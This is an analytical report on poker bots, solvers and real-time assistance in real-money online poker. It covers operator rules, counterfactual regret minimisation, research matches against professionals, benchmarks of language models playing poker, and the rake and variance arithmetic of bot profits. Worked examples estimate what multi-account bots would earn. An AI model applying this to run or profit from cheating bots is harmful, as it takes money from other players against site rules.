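# Poker Bots and Real-Time Assistance in Real-Money Online Poker

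## How online poker pays, and what bots, solvers and real-time assistance are

Online poker players bet against one another, and the company that runs the game, the operator, charges them a fee. Computer programs have been better than people at the two-player form of the game since at least 2017. That year Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, won $1,766,250 in chips from four professionals, according to Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*, a guide on the affiliate site VIP-Grinders. Anyone can now buy software that computes similar strategies. Yet people still play strangers online for real money, and their fees still keep operators in business. Either the owners of strong programs have not used them to win these players' money, or they have won it in amounts and places that let the games continue. Telling which requires knowing how money moves through an online poker table.

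### The game and its hidden cards

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages (three cards, then one, then one). Players bet before the first stage and again after each stage. Two players open the betting with forced bets, called the small blind and the big blind. Each player in turn can then fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise, and "no-limit" means that a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot without showing a card. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins it.

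In chess, both players see the whole board, so a program can look for the best move in the position, and that move is good against any opponent. A poker player has to guess which cards the opponent may hold, and the guess depends on how that opponent tends to play. The player's own bets also reveal information. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon stop calling, so a sound strategy includes betting some weak hands, in proportions that leave the opponent no profitable reply. Poker also involves luck, so the better player loses many hands and often whole weeks, and skill can take tens of thousands of hands to show.

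### Who pays whom

Poker players bet against each other, not against the operator. The operator takes rake, which is usually a few per cent of each pot up to a cap or, in tournaments, a fee on top of the entry. As a group, the players at a table therefore lose the amount of the rake.

In an invented example, two recreational players, who play for enjoyment and lose on average, lose $300 between them in an evening at a six-seat table. The operator takes $120 in rake, which leaves $180 for the other four players as a group, though some of them may still lose. If two players as good as those four replace the recreational players, nobody has an edge, and the six together lose the $120 rake. Even a superb player loses money on average against equally good opponents, because of the rake. In *A5 Labs Head of Security John Andress explains*, an interview on the blog of the security vendor GeoComply,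 Andress called casual players "the lifeblood of the business". His firm, A5 Labs, sells poker technology, so the remark is self-interested, but the arithmetic supports it.

Operators have more mixed incentives to keep bots out than their announcements suggest. Bots pay rake like any other player and fill seats at hours when few people play. But once a bot's owner withdraws money won from recreational players, the operator can't collect any more rake on it, and those players may not come back.

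Players measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands, written bb/100, which lets them compare one stake with another:

win rate = (profit ÷ big blind) ÷ (hands ÷ 100)

Someone who wins $1,000 over 20,000 hands at a table with blinds of $1 and $2 has won 500 big blinds, a win rate of 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands (2.5 bb/100). At $5/$10, where opponents are usually stronger, a player who kept the same win rate would make $5,000 over the same number of hands.

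Many operators and agents return part of the rake to the player, which is called rakeback. If the $1/$2 player paid $1,600 in rake over those 20,000 hands and got a quarter of it back, the $400 would add 1 bb/100, for a true win rate of 3.5 bb/100. With the same rakeback, a player who lost half a big blind per 100 hands at the table would finish half a big blind ahead. A bot that only breaks even at the table can therefore still make money if it plays enough hands.

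How many hands a bot can play depends on liquidity, the number of players and tables available at a given stake and time. A bot can run all night, but it can play $5/$10 only when there are opponents at that stake.

Online play also produces hand histories, files that record the cards shown and the actions taken in each hand. Players keep them to study their own game or to look for bots. Tracking programs turn them into statistics about opponents, such as how often each one folds to a raise. A heads-up display, or HUD, shows these statistics at the table during play.

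A superuser is a cheat who can see opponents' hidden cards, and so needs neither statistics nor strategy to win. In September 2026 a security researcher on X exposed attackers who had gained access to players' screens through software that ran alongside the poker client. Sofen's *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement* (2026) put the known targets at about 30 high-stakes players. One victim, the professional Ignacio Moron, estimated that he lost between $100,000 and $200,000, including $60,000 in 15 minutes, according to Richards's *Superuser Scandal* (2026). One site reportedly banned the account in question, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players. Such sums appear in the same news stories as bots, but they don't show how much better play earns, because a superuser wins by seeing opponents' cards.

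### Bots, real-time assistance and solver study

A solver is a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies for poker situations. The user enters the stacks, the bet sizes and the hands that each player might hold, and gets back how often to bet, call or fold with each hand. Serious players study this output as chess players study engine analysis, and no operator objects to that. What operators forbid depends on who chooses the action and when the help arrives. RedStar Poker, a site on the shared iPoker network, sets out its own rules in RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games*, and they separate the cases fairly cleanly:

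| Activity | Who chooses the action | When | RedStar Poker's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Software, with no person deciding | During the hand | Forbidden at all times |
| Real-time assistance (RTA) | A person following a solver, a chart or another person | During the hand | Forbidden at all times |
| Solver study | A person, alone | Between sessions | Allowed if the poker client is closed |
| Statistics from one's own hands | A person | During play or after | Allowed, with limits on what a HUD may show |

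Whether using a solver is study or cheating therefore depends on whether the player is in a game at the time. *RTA (real-time assistance)*, an entry on the training site PokerSkill, defines the term by the timing of the help, not the technology.

Other operators have similar rules. Patrickson quotes a term from GGPoker, one of the largest international sites: "Any decision made at the poker table must be made solely by you." PokerStars had most of these rules in writing by 2015. Its guide *Third Party Tools and Services* (2015) forbade bots, even an "auto-folder" that automatically folds bad hands, and any live advice that went beyond reporting data and statistics.

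It is less clear whether reference charts count as RTA. RedStar Poker bans reference material "beyond a basic level" while its client is open, which seems to allow a simple chart of starting hands. PokerNews, on Patrickson's account, counts such charts as RTA when they factor in stack sizes or earlier action.

Operators differ more sharply over HUDs. On 15 October 2026 GGPoker told its players to close all third-party poker software before opening its client. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) presented this as the end of HUDs on the site. Patrickson, in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*, disagreed. He wrote that GGPoker had only ever allowed its own built-in display, and that players had instead lost the freedom to leave trackers and table managers running for use elsewhere. He works for a GGPoker affiliate, but the company's explanation fits his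 version better. GGPoker said it had until then permitted a few outside programs that did not affect how hands are played, according to Miller's *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (2026). Miller dated the ban from 1 December, when automatic warnings in the client were due to start, while Patrickson wrote that it applied immediately.

### Equilibrium play and exploitative play

Solvers aim for equilibrium play, which in a two-player game means a strategy that no opponent can profitably exploit. Players call it "GTO", for game-theory optimal. The name is a little misleading, because such a strategy seldom wins the most.

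Suppose Ann and Bob reach the last round of betting with $100 in the pot. Ann is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob's middling hand beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet $100 or check, which means betting nothing and comparing hands. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

Ann always bets her strong hand. What she has to settle is how often to bluff with the worthless one. If she bluffs with it half the time, one in three of her bets is a bluff. Bob risks $100 to win $200, so he breaks even whether he calls or folds. If Bob calls half the time, Ann's bluffs win $100 as often as they lose $100. Neither can do better by changing alone, and that makes the pair of strategies an equilibrium. Write *b* for the share of worthless hands that Ann bluffs with and *c* for how often Bob calls. Her average return in dollars is then

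½(100 + 100*c*) + ½*b*(100 − 200*c*)

| Ann's strategy | Bob calls 30% | Bob calls 50% | Bob calls 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff half the time (equilibrium) | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Always bluff | $85 | $75 | $60 |
| Never bluff | $65 | $75 | $90 |

At equilibrium Ann gets $75 whatever Bob does. Exploitative play departs from equilibrium to win more from a particular opponent's mistakes. It wins Ann $10 more if Bob folds too much and $15 more if he calls too much. But if she bluffs constantly because she thinks Bob folds too much, and he actually calls too much, she gets $60, less than she could have had without knowing anything about him.

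The example somewhat overstates the advantage of exploitation, because it gives Bob no chance to blunder outright. In a full game, people also make mistakes that lose money against any competent strategy, such as calling with a hand that cannot beat even a bluff, and an equilibrium player profits from those without having to notice them. However, the guarantee holds only for two players, averaged over both seats and before rake, and no strategy has the same guarantee at a table of six.

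For someone who wants to make money, the size of the opponents' mistakes matters at least as much as the quality of the program. PokerSkill points out that a solver consulted mid-hand assumes certain hands and bet sizes for both players and cannot measure how far the real opponent departs from those assumptions. Information about who plays badly is valuable in itself, and RedStar Poker bans several tools that provide it: scripts that help a player choose a game, databases compiled by watching other people's hands, and a HUD feature that automatically colours each opponent as a "fish" (a weak player) or a "reg" (a regular).

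### Where people play for money

Large international sites such as GGPoker and PokerStars have the most liquidity because they draw players from many countries into the same games. Smaller brands such as RedStar Poker get some of the same benefit by sharing tables with other sites on a network.

Regulated national markets tend to be smaller, and their laws on bots vary. A French decree bans playing with the help of a "robot". *Guide en matière de lutte contre la fraude* (2026), published by the French gambling regulator, ANJ, applies that word to software that plays alone or advises a person, although operators may permit particular tools by contract. ANJ acknowledges that fraud is hard to prove and reminds operators that they may not withhold winnings on suspicion alone. Where they can prove fraud, it recommends sharing the cheat's gains among the other participants. Ontario's regulator,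 AGCO, requires operators to tell players that using a bot counts as cheating.

Britain has no such ban. Under the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16*, a technical standard for online gambling, operators must warn customers that they may be facing a bot or a person with software help, and must make clear which programs they allow. Under the accompanying guidance, operators should also warn the bot's owner that other customers may be able to exploit it. In the United States, each state licenses its own operators, and some states pool their players. WSOP Online runs one pool across four states, while GGPoker holds no US supplier approval (Thompson, *GGPoker holds no US supplier approval while WSOP Online's four-state pool runs*, 2026).

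Offshore sites accept players from places where the sites hold no local licence. ACR Poker, for example, is based in Costa Rica and serves parts of the United States without a local licence. Club apps host private poker clubs. The app supplies the tables, and the clubs and their agents handle the money.

The main questions in all these settings are how much bots and assisted players have earned, who kept the money, and how sites and other players responded. One interpretation is that poker is evidence that superhuman skill converts poorly into money, because rake, a shortage of weak opponents and operators' responses use up the advantage. Another is that poker is a poor test of this, because the amounts a program can win are small and the winners have strong reasons to keep quiet.

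## What controlled matches between poker AIs and professionals measured

Both interpretations depend on the assumption that the strongest programs play better than people do. The evidence for this comes mainly from matches that university researchers organised between 2008 and 2019. Researchers now test new programs mostly against other programs, because professionals are expensive to hire and luck affects poker results so much that a match has to run for weeks.

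### Computing a strategy from regret

These programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which finds an equilibrium by having a program play against itself. Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues published the method in 2007. Brown and Sandholm wrote in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that every competitive hold'em program had used some variant of CFR for at least six years.

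The program starts by playing at random. After each round it goes back over every decision and works out what each available action would have earned, compared with what its actual mix of actions earned. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the action's regret. In the next round it picks actions in proportion to their regrets and leaves out any action whose total is negative:

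probability of an action = its positive regret ÷ the sum of all positive regrets

If no action has a positive total, the program chooses at random again. It weights each decision by how often the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the player did everything possible to reach it, and "counterfactual" refers to this weight.

In round 1 of the bluffing game between Ann and Bob, which has a $100 pot and a $100 bet, both play at random. Ann bets half the time with either hand, and Bob calls half the time. Folding earns Bob nothing. Calling loses him $100 if Ann has the strong hand and wins him $200 if she is bluffing, and each happens a quarter of the time. Calling is therefore worth ¼ × (−100) + ¼ × 200 = $25, and Bob's half-and-half mix is worth $12.50. The first regret for each action is how much more it would have earned than the mix, which is $12.50 for calling and −$12.50 for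 folding. Only calling has a positive total regret, so Bob always calls in round 2.

The same sums for Ann tell her to bet every strong hand from round 2 and, since Bob now calls everything, to stop bluffing from round 3. That makes calling a mistake, and the regret for folding jumps:

| Round | Ann bets strong hand | Ann bluffs | Bob calls | Value of calling | Regret for calling after the round | Regret for folding after the round |
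|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $25 | 12.50 | −12.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% | $0 | 12.50 | −12.50 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | −$50 | 12.50 | 37.50 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 25% | −$50 | −25.00 | 50.00 |

Bob's 25% in round 4 is 12.50 ÷ (12.50 + 37.50). After that he stops calling, which eventually makes bluffing profitable again, and the two strategies keep changing in response to each other. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, CFR guarantees that the average of their strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In this game's equilibrium, Ann bluffs half the time and Bob calls half the time.

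### Shrinking the game and solving it again at the table

Real poker is far too big for this. Two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes, has just under 10¹⁴ decision points, and the no-limit game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). For years programmers therefore solved a smaller game and translated the answer back, a method called abstraction. They grouped similar hands, treating a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight as the same, and allowed only a few bet sizes. If the smaller game had bets of $100 and $200 and an opponent bet $150, the program had to treat the bet as one of the two or find a compromise.

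Abstraction left poker programs with large weaknesses. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and ten of those equal 1 bb/100. Moravčík and colleagues reported that four leading programs built on abstraction would each lose the equivalent of more than 300 bb/100 to an opponent who exploited them, while a player who folds every hand loses only 75 bb/100. But the simulated opponent had the exact probabilities of every action the programs might take. No one at a real table has that information, so a program could do very badly on this measure and still win money from people who never found its weaknesses.

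DeepStack, built by a team from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, solves the hand afresh each time it has to act instead of storing a complete strategy. It works from the actual cards and bets, uses the answer for one action and then discards it, a method called re-solving. Between decisions it keeps a record of how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and another of how much the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. A new solution must not let the opponent earn more than those recorded amounts, which keeps the solutions consistent with one another.

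Even one hand is too big to solve to the end, so DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and relies on a neural network to estimate the values beyond. The team trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated situations. They also proved that if the network's error stays below ε and each solution uses T rounds of CFR, a perfect opponent can win less than

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√T

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants of the game. The proof doesn't quite cover the program that played, because DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes of its own in order to act at human speed. With that shortcut it took under five seconds per decision on a single gaming graphics card.

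### The matches

Polaris, an earlier Alberta program, beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em in Las Vegas in 2008. In 2015 Cepheus essentially solved the same game, with a computed strategy against which even a perfect opponent could win next to nothing. Because this result came from a calculation rather than a match, it produced no win rate against people.

Programs took longer to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. In 2015 a team of professionals beat a program called Claudico by 9 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), but 80,000 hands were not enough to settle whether luck explained the result. In the usual research format, each player starts every hand with 200 big blinds and can lose them all in that hand. A player who wins 5 bb/100, which professionals consider a good margin, needs 4,000 hands on average to win that much.

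In later matches, researchers corrected for some of the luck with a method called AIVAT. If a card raises a player's expected winnings by two big blinds, AIVAT subtracts two big blinds from that player's result. It makes a similar correction for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities the researchers know. In the DeepStack match, this cut the standard deviation by 85%. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the researchers needed roughly a fortieth as many hands.

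DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries, one at a time, in November and December 2016. It won 49 bb/100 over 44,852 hands, about two-thirds of what the professionals would have lost by folding every hand. Adjusting for luck with AIVAT barely changed the figure. However, the players described themselves as professionals when they signed up, only the top three won prizes (the largest was 5,000 Canadian dollars), and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack won 39 bb/100 from those 11. The best of them lost an estimated 7 bb/100, which could have been due to chance.

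Libratus faced tougher opponents than DeepStack did. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the two-player game, using abstraction early in a hand and re-solving only towards the end. It won $1,766,250 in chips with a big blind of $100, or about 15 bb/100. DeepStack's win rate was three times as high, but the opponents differed so much that the comparison is weak evidence of which program was stronger.

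Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had built Libratus, then moved to the six-player game that most people play. Their program Pluribus computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and follows it in the first betting round, then searches for a better one during play in later rounds. The search allows for the possibility that any player will switch to folding more, calling more or raising more later in the hand, so a lopsided strategy scores badly. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't reveal the one it has.

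In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals, drawn each day from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Over 10,000 hands it won 4.8 bb/100 after the AIVAT correction. The standard error was 2.5, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 10. The published one-sided test for profitability gave a p-value of 0.028, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. In a second experiment, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and lost 3.2 bb/100 on average, so each copy won about 0.6 bb/100 from them.

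| Program | Players at the table | Human opponents | Hands | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 2 | 33 self-described professionals | 44,852 | won 49 |
| Libratus | 2 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | won 15 |
| Pluribus, one copy | 6 | 5 at a time from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | won 4.8 |
| Pluribus, five copies | 6 | Elias or Ferguson | 10,000 | won 3.2 between them |

Computing Pluribus's advance strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 of rented computing. That was 12,400 core-hours, while Libratus had needed more than 15 million, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary server processors and took about 20 seconds a hand, roughly twice as fast as professionals play. By 2019, hardware was no longer a barrier to running a superhuman bot at a six-seat table, but writing one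 still took expertise. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but withheld the code because people play poker for money.

### Commercial solvers and language models

Companies have since built programs of this kind into products. GTO Wizard sells poker training, and its AI computes strategies during play for many formats, including games with rake and more than two players. In 2022 the company tested it against Slumbot, the bot that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. Its developers reported in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) that the AI won 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Slumbot is still hard for academic programs to beat. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a new bot, trained for four days, that finished 1.4 bb/100 ahead of Slumbot after 900,000 hands, within the margin of error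 of 3.7.

General-purpose language models play much worse than these specialised programs, though they have improved fast. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard's AI, with no tools and no special training. GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100, about twice what a player would lose by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 lost 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20. Some errors were very basic, such as GPT-5.3 misreading about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. It also re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, which an attentive opponent would soon notice.

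In May 2026 Li and colleagues tested newer language models against the same opponent, GTO Wizard's AI. GPT-5.5 lost 13 bb/100 on its own. They then gave it a library of rules written by experienced players, in a framework called PokerSkill (the same name as the training site). Ordinary code classified the cards and betting, looked up the relevant advice and removed unreasonable actions, and the model chose from the remaining actions. Its loss fell to 5.7 bb/100. The rules without a language model also lost 13 bb/100, so neither part alone explains the improvement. All three models tested this way lost less to GTO Wizard's AI than Slumbot had, though they never played Slumbot directly.

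At low stakes, the cost of running the model matters too. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a hand in these tests, or 15 bb/100 at a $1/$2 table, which is three times a strong professional's win rate. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 7 cents a hand, or 3.5 bb/100 at the same stakes. GPT-5.3 had taken more than five minutes a hand in GTO Wizard's test, which is far too slow for an online table.

A language model can also leave some or all of the play to another program. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, 2026) got its best results by letting a model call an external solver. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, models wrote poker bots, which then played one another at six-seat tables. Someone trying to make money would have good reason to use a model as a programmer, since they wouldn't have to pay for the model's reasoning on every hand.

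The newest models are probably better still. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks current models on ten games, including two-player no-limit hold'em, but the models play one another, so the ranking doesn't show how any of them would do against professionals or a solver.

### Why equilibrium play loses its guarantee at a six-player table

All the language-model results against GTO Wizard, like those of DeepStack and Libratus, come from two-player games, where the guarantee for equilibrium play holds. If such a game has several equilibria and Ann and Bob each compute one separately, their two strategies still form an equilibrium.

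This does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate it with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If three players each work out a different even spacing and take their own place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. Even when the players start out evenly spaced, one who moves next to another leaves that player worse off, though that player did nothing wrong.

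Something similar can happen at a poker table, where one player's mistake may cost a second player money and benefit a third. CFR has not been proven to reach an equilibrium with six players, and even if it did, the equilibrium would not protect the player using it. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a program that consistently beat strong professionals. The evidence that Pluribus works comes from its results over 20,000 hands against 15 people. Those results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days of the main experiment, which suggests that the professionals found no weakness they could exploit in that time, though regular opponents on a poker site would have months to look for one.

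### From professionals to weak players

A bot's win rate against professionals is a poor guide to how much it would win from recreational players, the opponents its owner would look for. GTO Wizard's researchers call errors that lose money even to an equilibrium player expected value (EV) mistakes. They call a reasonable action taken too often or too seldom, such as Bob's calling 80% of the time, a frequency mistake. It costs him money only if Ann adjusts to it.

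Programs like Pluribus play a fixed strategy without adapting to their opponents, so they profit from EV mistakes but mostly not from other weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm explained that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability. Recreational players make more EV mistakes than professionals, so Pluribus would very likely have won more than 4.8 bb/100 with a few of them at the table, but the matches did not measure how much more. A good human player might have won more than Pluribus from these recreational players by adapting to them.

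Tests of language models show how much a win rate depends on the opponent. In GTO Wizard's test, Grok 4 lost 60 bb/100, hardly better than folding every hand. Against other language models in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it won 27 bb/100, the third-best result reported. *Game Arena* ran 900,000 two-player hands and dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce luck. The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, and *Game Arena* let models see each other's cards after every hand. Still, a player who loses badly to a solver can win heavily from opponents who make worse mistakes.

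### What the organisers took care of

In the research matches, the organisers recruited the opponents and paid them to keep playing. In the Pluribus experiment with five professionals, they guaranteed each player at least 40 cents a hand and divided $50,000 among the players according to their results. Pluribus won $48,000 in virtual money, according to the technology site TechSpot, while the professionals earned real money.

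A bot on a poker site has to find its own opponents and pay rake, and the win rates above account for neither. The professionals in the matches also had little reason to leave when they were losing, whereas an online player can leave after ten bad minutes. The organisers chose strong opponents, but a bot's owner wants weak ones, who may be playing at other stakes or hours, or at tables already full of good players looking for them.

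The programs also didn't need to pass for human. Pluribus often made the first bet of a round after only calling in the previous one, a play that is conventionally considered a mistake and that professionals make far less often. In a research match this was a finding about strategy, but on a poker site the same habit, repeated over thousands of recorded hands, could help an operator link several accounts to one program and freeze their balances before the owner withdrew the money.

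## How much a winning edge can earn after rake, variance and limited tables

Even if no operator ever notices a bot, its owner's income depends on how much the bot wins per hand, how many hands it plays and at what stakes:

profit = (net win rate ÷ 100) × hands × big blind + rakeback − costs

The net win rate is what the bot wins at the table after rake, in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Costs include computing, accounts and any balance an operator confiscates.

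Suppose one account plays at six $0.50/$1 tables, each dealing 75 hands an hour, for ten hours a day and 25 days a month. If it wins five big blinds per 100 hands after rake, it makes $5,625 a month over 112,500 hands. A bot's owner can run several such accounts at once, though a determined person could keep the same hours on one.

The owner can also move up in stakes. The same win rate over the same number of hands would earn $56,250 at $5/$10, but only $562.50 at $0.05/$0.10. No likely improvement to a program would raise its win rate tenfold, so once a bot is good enough to win, its income depends more on where it can play than on further improvement.

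### What rake does to a small edge

Mitchell (2026), in *Poker Rake Explained*, gives the formula for capped rake as

rake = min(pot × percentage, cap)

A 5% rake capped at $3 takes $2 from a $40 pot and $3, or 1.5%, from a $200 pot. Caps rise much more slowly than stakes, so rake takes far more big blinds from small games than from big ones.

PokerStars takes no rake from a hand that ends before the first shared cards are dealt, according to PokerInfluencers' *PokerStars Review*, an affiliate guide updated in April 2026. In other hands at tables of five or more players, it takes 5% of the pot, up to $2.50, at $0.50/$1, and 4.5%, up to $3, at both $5/$10 and $25/$50.

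The rake a player pays per 100 hands also depends on the size of the pots. NachosPoker's *Table & Site Selection*, a guide from a coaching company, gives PokerStars' average rake at $0.50/$1 as 56.7 big blinds per 100 hands for the whole table, or about 9.5 for each of six players. The cap limits the rake at higher stakes, so a $5/$10 table pays at most $300 per 100 hands, which is 30 big blinds for the table and 5 for each player.

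Pluribus won 4.8 bb/100 from professionals in a match without rake. The last column shows what would have been left of that edge on PokerStars:

| Stake | Cap in big blinds | Rake per player (bb/100) | Pluribus's 4.8 bb/100 after rake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50/$1 | 2.5 | about 9.5 | about −4.7 |
| $5/$10 | 0.3 | at most 5 | −0.2 or better |
| $25/$50 | 0.06 | at most 1 | 3.8 or better |

A bot that pays average rake at $0.50/$1 has to win about 14.5 bb/100 before rake to keep 5 bb/100. That is three times what Pluribus won, and the bot can do it only against much weaker players. NachosPoker tells its students that weak players are the only source of profit at almost all stakes.

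Some sites charge more rake than others in big games. According to a player's post on GTO Wizard's feedback board, rake caps at ClubWPT Gold in April 2026 reached $20 in a game with blinds of $5 and $10 and a third forced bet of $20, so the rake on a large pot there can be more than six times that at PokerStars' $5/$10 tables.

Rakeback returns some of this money. At the average rake, the account in the worked month would pay about $10,600 a month, or $127,000 a year. PokerStars returns 15% to 40% of rake to ordinary customers and 50% to 60% to those who pay more than $100,000 a year, according to PokerInfluencers. At 50%, the account would get back about $5,300 a month, nearly as much as it won at the table. A bot with only Pluribus's edge would roughly break even, losing about $5,200 at the table and getting the same $5,300 back. Careful players enter fewer pots and pay less rake than average,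 which would make both the loss and the refund smaller.

Some operators pay extra for play at particular times. For a week from 30 September 2026, 888 offered an extra 30% rakeback during two hours each day (Pitt, 2026, *888's Cash Game Players to Receive 30% Extra Rakeback During Happy Hour*). Such offers are meant to fill tables, and a bot's owner can collect them as easily as anyone else.

### How long luck can hide an edge

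A no-limit player's result over 100 hands typically has a standard deviation of about 100 big blinds, twenty times the 5 big blinds that a good player expects to win. The uncertainty in a measured win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(hands ÷ 100)

After 100,000 hands, the standard error of a measured win rate is still about 3.2 bb/100. A player who has won 5 bb/100 over that many hands could plausibly have a true win rate between −1 and 11 bb/100.

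| Hands | Standard error (bb/100) | Chance that a 5 bb/100 winner is behind | Chance that a 2 bb/100 winner is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 31% | 42% |
| 112,500 (the worked month) | 3.0 | 5% | 25% |
| 1,350,000 (a year of such months) | 0.9 | almost none | 1% |

The post about ClubWPT Gold quotes a player who won 10 bb/100 over 30,000 hands and felt much more skilled than their opponents. The standard error for that sample is about 5.8 bb/100, so a lucky player with no edge could have had the same result. Many claims about bots' win rates rest on samples of this size and deserve the same caution.

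Luck is less of a problem for an owner of several bots. Ten accounts running the same program at separate tables play 1,125,000 hands in a month. At 5 bb/100 they would make $56,250 on average at $0.50/$1, with a standard deviation of about $10,600, and a losing month would be extremely rare. It is much harder to find out whether a new version of the program is better. The owner would need about eight million hands with each version to detect an improvement of 1 bb/100 at two standard errors, unless they corrected for luck as the researchers did with AIVAT.

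The owner also needs enough money to survive a losing run. If the winnings stay in the account, the chance of eventually going broke is roughly

e^(−2*wB*/*s*²)

where *B* is the starting balance in big blinds, and *w* and *s* are the win rate and standard deviation per 100 hands. For a bot that wins 5 bb/100, a balance of 3,000 big blinds brings the risk down to 5%. That is $3,000 at $0.50/$1. At 2 bb/100 it takes 7,500 big blinds.

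These are small sums for a business, and putting in more money wouldn't make the bot win any faster at the same tables. To earn more, its owner has to find more seats or move up to bigger games, where the opponents are usually better.

### What a year of recorded hands showed

The worked month assumes a win rate, while *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) measures what players actually won. It uses records of 76.9 million no-limit hold'em hands, bought from a company that collected them at online tables. The hands were played on one major site between October 2009 and September 2010, at big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10. With about six players in each hand, that gave 456 million individual results from 611,484 accounts.

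Only 32% of the accounts finished ahead after rake, and 37.5% would have done so without it. Rakeback and bonuses, which the data exclude, would have put a few more in profit. Most accounts (59%) played fewer than 100 hands, while the most active 1% played 58.5% of all hands. The share of winning accounts therefore reflects casual players more than the regulars a bot would meet.

The study then tested whether the same people kept winning. It ranked the 36,570 accounts with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by win rate, adjusted for how uncertain that rate was. Of the top tenth who played again in the next six months, 20.7% finished in the top tenth again and 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth. Luck alone would have put 10% in each. The best 1% were 11 times as likely to finish in the best 1% again as chance would predict.

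In simulations from the same data, the best 1% of players finished ahead of the worst 1% three times out of four after about 1,500 hands, and 96% of the time after 10,000. The two groups differed by 21 bb/100, four times the edge in the one-month example above, so the difference in skill showed in far fewer hands than in that calculation. The simulations imply a standard deviation of about 85 bb/100, which suggests that the round figure of 100 is slightly too high.

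Potter van Loon and colleagues cite work by Croson, Fishman and Pope that found persistent skill in poker tournaments. Past finishes in major tournaments predicted later ones about as well as they do in golf.

For a bot's owner, the useful comparison is between what the best regulars won and what they paid. The study reports win rates before rake, and its figures for average winnings with and without rake show how much the operator took:

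| Big blind | Top tenth in the second six months, before rake (bb/100) | Average rake per player (bb/100) | Top tenth after average rake (bb/100) | Most won by one account in the year, after rake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 7.4 | 9.4 | −2.0 | about $2,900 |
| $2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 | about $53,000 |
| $10 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | about $313,000 |

Careful players enter fewer pots, so the top tenth probably paid less rake than average, and their true results were likely somewhat better than the fourth column suggests. Still, 5 bb/100 after rake was well above what good regulars made at any of these stakes. A superhuman program could have beaten that, though the data aren't enough to tell by how much. The games have also changed since 2010, when players had no modern solvers to study with.

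The biggest winner at the $0.25 tables made less than the account in the worked example would win in a month. The biggest winner at the $10 tables made $313,000, which would be an excellent income for a person. These are minimum figures, because the company that collected the hands missed some and the study covered only three stakes. The busiest account played about 765,000 recorded hands in the year, while the account in the example would play 1.35 million.

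### How much money and how many tables there are

Poker brings operators only a small share of their online gambling revenue. In New Jersey, they kept $20.1 million from poker in the first eight months of 2026, 2.8% less than a year earlier. All online casino games, including poker, brought in $2.40 billion in the first nine months, according to USPoker's *New Jersey iGaming win climbs 13.0% in September* (2026). Ontario's poker revenue was C$59 million in the 2024–25 financial year, about 2% of the province's online gambling revenue (Drummond, 2026, *Ontario Tightens iGaming Standards as Centralized Self-Exclusion Program Nears Launch*).

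Operators' revenue gives a sense of scale for what winning players can make, though it doesn't limit it, because losing players pay for both. If someone placed one bot at every table and each won 5 big blinds per 100 hands after rake, the bots would win roughly a tenth as much as the operator at PokerStars' $0.50/$1 rates, where the operator takes about 57 big blinds per 100 hands from each table. In the 2009–10 data, which include bigger games with lighter rake, they would have won about a fifth as much.

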